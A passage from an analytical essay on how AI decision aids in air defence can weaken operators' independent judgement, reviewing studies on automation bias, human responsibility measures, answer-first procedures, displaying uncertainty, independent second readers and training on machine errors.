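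A long list of options can still leave out the most important alternative. Suppose the first tool classifies an airliner as an attacker. The second and third can then produce hundreds of options for dealing with an attacker, all of them wrong because they rely on that classification. The commander can choose from many actions but has only one account of what the aircraft is. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a shared display shortens the operator's "70 per cent hostile" to "hostile" and omits the 30 per cent chance that the aircraft is an airliner.

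Errors can also build up along the chain. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. Therefore, a figure for one tool, such as the 97 per cent from DASH 3, cannot show how often a chain of tools will give the commander a sound plan.

If a machine produces a plan in one minute and a person would have needed 19, the commander could spend the 18 minutes saved looking for mistakes. But a command may use the time to do more work instead. In MASH, an Air Force captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could do five or six in that time with the tool. That leaves about 10 minutes for each, which may be enough, but is much less time than the team used to spend building the plan and learning about the situation along the way.

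Checking is also harder when software produces many solutions. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person checking them all in an hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. People would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would determine which possibilities they considered.

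### Authority without independent judgement

"We always will have the human as the final decision-maker," Finney told SIGNAL Media. In the same article, Ohlund describes two ways to arrange this. With a "human in the loop", the person helps create the options. With a "human on the loop", the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. The person has the same formal authority in both but does much less of the thinking in the second.

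In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) would give machines more of the work that precedes a decision. They argue that a situation can change while people are still interpreting it, leaving their assessment out of date before they act. Machines would therefore observe and interpret events continuously, within limits that people set, and carry out orders. A person would supervise the machines and keep the decision, because Murray and colleagues consider losing accountability for the use of force unacceptable.

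They also want people to keep their role in interpreting the situation, but it is hard to see how people can do that if machines decide whether a silent, descending aircraft is an attacker or an airliner. A person who sets the criteria in advance has some control over that judgement, but has not judged this particular aircraft.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure how much the person contributes. Their measure concerns causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to the outcome, which may differ from legal or moral responsibility. It starts from how hard a person's choices are to predict:

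responsibility = *H*(choice, given the machine's output) ÷ *H*(choice)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two options with probabilities *p* and *q*, *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*, which equals 1 when the options are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose an operator and a machine each call half of all aircraft hostile. Without seeing the machine's label, an observer can only guess the operator's answer, so *H* is 1. If the operator's answer matches the label 90 per cent of the time, whichever label appears, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 and the operator's responsibility is 47 per cent. At 99 per cent agreement, responsibility falls to 8 per cent. An operator who always repeats the label has a responsibility of zero, even if the rules assign the decision to the operator.

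To test the measure, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting one rectangle on each trial. Defective rectangles tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good ones. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. Half of the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one. Every student worked with both a more accurate and a less accurate machine. The more accurate machine caught 87 per cent of defective items and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of good ones, while the less accurate machine caught 69 per cent and wrongly flagged 31 per cent.

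Douer and Meyer then compared the students' responsibility with that of an ideal player who combined both sources of information correctly.

| Student's own ability | Machine | Ideal player's responsibility | Students' responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

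In the situation shown in the second row, an ideal player would have left almost everything to the machine, but the students contributed nearly four times as much as they should have. Together, the students and the machine had a sensitivity of 2.0, which measures the ability to tell good items from bad. The machine alone had a sensitivity of 2.3, so the students would have done better by following its light every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to students overestimating their own ability.

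The students were fairly good at judging how much they had contributed. In the hard version, they rated their own contribution at 4.3 out of 7 with the less accurate machine and 2.5 with the more accurate one. They also thought that another person using the more accurate machine would be less responsible for the results. But they found out after every trial whether they had been right, which helped them learn how accurate the machine was, and an air-defence operator rarely gets such feedback.

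Douer and Meyer conclude that simply putting a person in the loop does not ensure a meaningful contribution. Their experiment supports this, but also shows that a larger human contribution can make the result worse. The measure does not distinguish good contributions from bad ones, so an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent.

A low score also does not prove that someone copied the machine. Suppose an operator never looks at the label, and both the operator and the machine are right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. They will agree about 82 per cent of the time because both are usually right, and the operator's responsibility score will be 68 per cent. The score measures how far a person's answers differ from what the machine's output would predict. To find out whether the person judged independently, a researcher would also need to know how that person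 would have answered without the machine.

How much a person should contribute also depends on how the designers tuned the machine. In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer set the more accurate machine to catch 99.6 per cent of defects, which meant that it also wrongly flagged 65 per cent of good items. A red light was then right only about half the time. According to their model, the ideal responsibility of a low-ability player rises from 12 to 73 per cent, although the machine is just as good at telling the two kinds of item apart. Designers of an air-defence system also have reason to tune it so that it almost never misses an attacker. Its "hostile" labels would then include many airliners, and even an operator who is worse than the machine at reading the radar would need to rely much more on their own reading.

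## Ways to protect the person's own judgement

Operators can rely on their own reading of the radar only if they have made one, so a simple protection is to have them give their reading before the machine's label appears. A command could also change what the screen shows alongside the label, add a second person who has not seen the label, or train operators on the machine's mistakes. Few military trials have tested these measures, so most of the evidence comes from medicine.

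### Answering before the machine

In a person-first procedure, the operator studies the track, records "hostile", "airliner" or "unidentified" with a degree of confidence, and only then sees the machine's label. During that first look, the label cannot steer the operator's attention, supply a starting estimate or end the search early. The operator can still give the label too much weight after seeing it.

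Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who diagnosed first. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, and the difference came mostly from findings not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent.

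Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 per cent. On the findings with the least disputed answers, the person-first group did slightly worse when the AI was right (94 per cent correct, against 96) and slightly better when it was wrong (66 per cent, against 62). Answering first may have made them rely less on the AI, but with so few radiologists these differences could easily be chance. The person-first group revised only about 5 per cent of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. An operator who commits to an answer first may disregard good advice.

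*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after consulting it. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, but the difference between 82 and 85 could be due to chance. The physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds, against 631), though this difference could also be due to chance. A radar operator with only a minute to decide could not spare that long, so their own first answer would have to be a single word given within a few seconds.

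The trial also showed that a physician's answers could influence the AI's output. Physicians who answered before using the AI pasted their answers into it along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of 29 such cases, its output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen any. A physician could easily have mistaken this repetition for confirmation. In a command, the machine should record its final label before it receives the operator's answer.

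A mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane found almost no benefit from having radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's recommendation. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed these wrong recommendations in 36.1 per cent of cases when they saw them first, and changed a correct reading to match them in 33.9 per cent when they saw them second. The first figure may include radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category without the AI, so seeing its recommendation first may not have influenced them more.

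By contrast, Kunar's volunteers missed fewer targets when they searched before the marks appeared. Answering first may help more with finding things than with classifying them. Its surest benefit is a record of the operator's confidence before and after seeing the machine's label. A commander who reads "70 per cent before the label, 90 per cent after" knows how much of the operator's certainty came from the machine, and can avoid counting the label twice.

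The record should include the person's confidence in their own answer, which helps to predict whether they will switch to the machine's. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered and then saw an AI's prediction. They switched to the AI's answer in 81.8 per cent of disagreements when their initial confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and in 35.9 per cent when it was at the highest.

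Operators might prefer to see the machine's answer after making their own assessment. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports that radiologists preferred AI marks to appear after they had finished their own review. But other parts of the display can reveal the answer early. In the screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the worklist showed which examinations the AI had tagged "normal" before anyone opened them. Some radiologists read all of those in one batch and then switched to different software for the rest. The colour of a track's symbol, or the track's place in a list, could similarly reveal the machine's answer to an operator.

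### A judgement and a verdict on the machine's answer

In the 2024 delegation experiment, people who had to agree or disagree with a label were, if anything, slightly more willing to hand pictures over to the AI afterwards. Asking operators to confirm a label may therefore not give the same protection, even though it gives them a reason to check the label and may be quicker.

Both effects could be real, but neither is evidence about procedures in which the person judges first, because everyone in that experiment saw the AI's annotation first. Operators who are asked "Do you agree that this is hostile?" start from the machine's answer, so their reply cannot show what they would have said without it. If they are asked "What is this aircraft?" before the label appears, they have to work from the radar. If answering then commits them to a reading, it is their own, as with the veterinary radiologists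 who hardly ever revised theirs.

Operators may become too attached to the machine's answer if they are asked to confirm it, or to their own if they are asked to answer first. If there is time for only one question and the concern is loss of independence, it is better to ask operators for their own answer first.

### Showing the conditions behind a recommendation

A recommendation is easier to check if the operator can see the circumstances in which the machine made it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with a simulated Mars landing. Participants recruited through Prolific played the commander of an orbiting spacecraft and decided whether to land a probe on a proposed trajectory. An AI "Mission Computer" assessed the same trajectory. Each of the two phases had 90 participants, who completed six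 practice missions and then ten real ones.

Some groups got no information about the conditions. Others saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some of these groups also had to answer questions, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Everyone then studied six charts of the trajectory, on subjects such as heating and acceleration. Half of the groups also had to mark each chart "good", "bad" or "maybe".

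The researchers compared the person's answer with the AI's at up to three checkpoints. Only the groups with context had the first checkpoint, where participants judged whether conditions were safe or risky. At the second, everyone decided whether to land before seeing the AI's recommendation. At the third, they made their final decision after seeing it. The AI's recommendation was always correct in one phase of the study and correct 60 per cent of the time in the other.

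| Agreement with the AI about landing | AI always correct | AI correct 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before its recommendation, without context | 60–85% | 60–75% |
| Before its recommendation, with context | 80–95% | 55–70% |
| Final decision | About 90% with or without context | With more context, rose towards 100% when the AI was right and fell towards 40% when it was wrong |

The fall in agreement with wrong recommendations was statistically significant and is the best evidence here that context protects people's judgement. Even with context, participants accepted roughly two in five wrong recommendations.

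The experiment's design also favoured context in two ways. The AI failed in particular weather, and the context screens showed the weather, so participants could see what predicted its mistakes. After the first checkpoint, the AI also gave these groups its own assessment of the conditions, which was always correct, and some of their advantage may have come from that. Because everyone judged the trajectory before seeing the recommendation, the experiment cannot show whether context would help an operator who sees the recommendation first.

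Participants who had context reported more effort and mental demand, but they found the task less frustrating when the AI was always right. Marking the charts tended to make the work more demanding and did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) then compared context with a one-sentence explanation of the AI's recommendation. The analysis covered 180 people but reused data from the earlier work for the baseline and context groups. When the AI was right 60 per cent of the time, people made the correct final decision in about 70 per cent of missions with neither context nor an explanation, and in about 80 per cent with either or both. Context and explanations increased mental demand by similar amounts.

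People who had only an explanation switched to the AI's answer slightly more often than people who had context. Srivastava and Feigh take this as a sign that explanations encourage reliance. The evidence for this is weak, because their test compares all four groups at once, and the p-value they report, far below 0.0001, does not match their F statistic, which implies about 0.02. The reported times are also doubtful, since an average of roughly 3 seconds for a baseline mission is hardly enough to look at six charts.

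Other results on explanations conflict. In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed wrong recommendations half as often, about 17 or 18 per cent of the time, when they had heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the AI. But the heatmaps came in the third round, after the same six people had read the same images twice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which clinicians working with a biased AI were right 61.7 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

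### Why more agreement does not prove better awareness

When the AI was always correct, anyone who became more accurate necessarily agreed with it more. In an earlier report of the same phase, *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh call agreement a "crude measure" of shared awareness and acknowledge that it was confounded with performance.

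Making the AI wrong 40 per cent of the time only partly solves this. A person who was always right would then agree with the AI 60 per cent of the time, so the researchers treated that rate as ideal. But a person with a poor grasp of the situation can reach the same rate, as this invented example of 100 missions shows.

| Participant | Agrees with the AI | Makes the right decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
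| Is always right | 60 | 100 |
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Follows half of its right recommendations and three-quarters of its wrong ones | 60 | 40 |

The 2023 study also separated the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones, which distinguishes these people but cannot show why they agreed with the AI. A participant might abort because they misread the heating chart, while the AI recommended aborting because of a dust storm. Questions with factual answers, like the one about the nearest satellite, come closer to measuring awareness, but only some groups had to answer them.

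### Uncertainty and rival classifications

A display that shows "60 per cent hostile, 40 per cent airliner" reminds the operator that the aircraft could be an airliner, so a slight leaning towards "hostile" is less likely to become a settled belief. Adding a percentage to a firm label may not have the same effect. The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in every finding, with a red triangle beside any that scored 60 per cent or more. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings that scored 55 to 59, but 48 per cent of those that scored 60 to 65.

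The AI's uncertainty was almost the same for both sets, so the triangle probably accounts for much of the jump. The jump was smaller, from 25 to 40 per cent, among radiologists who had answered first. If a warning symbol has this much influence, a designer might do better to show both possibilities for borderline tracks than to label them "hostile".

A score that looks like a probability also has to be accurate as one. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* warns that an output of 87 is not an 87 per cent chance of cancer. Before displaying "60 per cent hostile", a command would need to check that about 60 in 100 aircraft given that score are hostile.

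Rival classifications could reduce accuracy if they make operators doubt correct labels. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite earlier work in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI, whether or not the AI was correct.

Operators also need to be free to answer "unidentified", which people seldom do once they have AI advice. One option is to show the AI's label only on request. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants asked for the AI's advice much less often when money was at stake. An operator who rarely asks would judge more independently but miss more good advice.

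### Marking which sensors a label rests on

A "radar only" note beside the label could warn operators not to count the same radar data twice. It may not be enough, since the radiologists in Agarwal's study double-counted even though they knew that the AI used only the X-ray in front of them. A blunter message, such as "based on nothing you have not seen", might work better, but it would need testing.

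Mishra and colleagues come closest to such a test. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw what it had concluded from each source. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed.

People who could see that the sources agreed followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing that the sources disagreed did not change people's decisions, and the extra detail did not make the AI's errors easier to spot.

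Trusting two sources that agree is usually sensible, and participants could not have known that agreement meant nothing in this study. On a ship, the value of agreement depends on whether the sources are independent. Ignoring a conflict is harder to defend. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

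### A second reader who has not seen the label

An independent second reader can catch a mistake that the machine's label has passed on to the first reader, but this takes a second person's time and leads to many disagreements. If two operators are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 4 per cent of aircraft, but they will disagree about 32 per cent, and someone will have to settle those cases. A command could limit this work by using second readers only when it is considering firing.

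Breast screening, where two people commonly read each mammogram, gives some idea of the trade-offs. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which an AI replaced one of two radiologists. This halved the number of human readings, and about as many cancers were found, but 38 per cent more cases went to arbitration.

The same paper reports a new experiment in which a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. So people who see a machine's answer do not always defer to it. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 per cent, against 85.0 per cent with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms.

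Two people working without a machine are not necessarily safer than people working with one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Cancers were found between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. These results cannot show how far the radiologists judged the scans independently of the AI.

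Keeping the second reader independent also conflicts with the purpose of a common operating picture. The National Academies recommend displays that let one position see how another has interpreted the same information. This helps coordination, but a second reader should not see another's interpretation until they have given their own answer.

### Training with the machine's errors

Operators who have seen a machine fail should have a better idea of when to doubt it. Moher's volunteers learned how far to rely on the red circles just by working with them. But none of the studies described here compared operators trained on a machine's errors with operators trained without them, so the evidence for such training is indirect.

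Ordinary expertise gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and online participants answered questions about tutoring. When a wrong AI label was the only help they had, the tutors got 66 per cent of the questions wrong and the online participants 75.5 per cent. Participants who had no AI made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

Training would have to include cases where the machine misses something, as well as false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell by 32 percentage points when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the images less. According to an editorial discussed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), experienced radiologists handled false alarms well but tended to miss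 what the AI had missed. An operator who practises only on airliners wrongly labelled "hostile" may not learn to notice an attacker that the machine has failed to label.

Choosing how many machine errors to include in training is hard. If a machine is right 97 per cent of the time, a trainee will meet about three errors in 100 tracks. Raising that to 30 gives more practice but could also teach the trainee to reject correct labels. Teaching the conditions in which the machine fails partly avoids this problem, if somebody knows those conditions. AuntMinnieEurope advises radiology residents to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, which after a year shows where the AI goes wrong. An update can make that knowledge obsolete, so Diagnostic Imaging advises new local checks after each one.

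### A test a command could run

A command with a simulator could test whether a label distorts its operators' awareness. It would randomly assign trained crews to see the machine's label first, to judge each track before seeing the label, or to work without a machine. All crews would watch the same simulated tracks. The machine would be right on, say, 80 per cent of both attackers and airliners, and the crews would know this. The label would come from a separate sensor for half of the tracks and from the radar data the crew already had for the other half.

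Shortly before each decision to fire, the researchers would pause the simulation and ask the crew whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, how likely it is to be hostile, and where it will be in a minute. Person-first crews would answer before and after seeing the label. Crews without a machine would answer twice, with a neutral message in between, to show how much people change their answers without a label. A few crews in each condition should skip the questions, in case answering them affects the decision.

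The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. If average beliefs vary between crews with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the test needs about 36 crews per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. If every crew worked in all three conditions, in random order and with different tracks, about 18 crews in total might be enough, assuming the differences within crews also have a standard deviation of 15 points. However, a crew misled in one session may be more suspicious in the next.

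The researchers could count over-reliance and under-reliance in the crews' decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Neither count would prove distortion, because that depends on whether a crew's belief moves further than the machine's label justifies. For example, suppose that crews without a machine put the chance that an aircraft is hostile at 70 per cent. If the machine labels the aircraft hostile, a higher estimate from crews who see the label would show distortion only if the increase were larger than the label justifies.

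| Belief of crews who saw the label first | If the label came from their own radar data | If it came from a separate sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | Correct | Too low by 20 points |
| 80% | Too high by 10 points | Too low by 10 points |
| 90% | Too high by 20 points | Correct |

A reliable rise above 70 per cent in the middle column would therefore show distortion, if the crews had already made full use of their radar data. If machine-first and person-first crews saw the same radar data and the same label but ended with different beliefs, at least one group would be wrong, and comparing their beliefs with the calculated answer would show which.

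Answers to the question about climbing or descending would be even clearer evidence. If crews who were first shown the label "hostile" reported a climbing airliner as descending more often than crews without a machine did, the label would have changed what they thought the radar showed. The machine's good record could not justify that mistake, because the correct altitude was on the screen.
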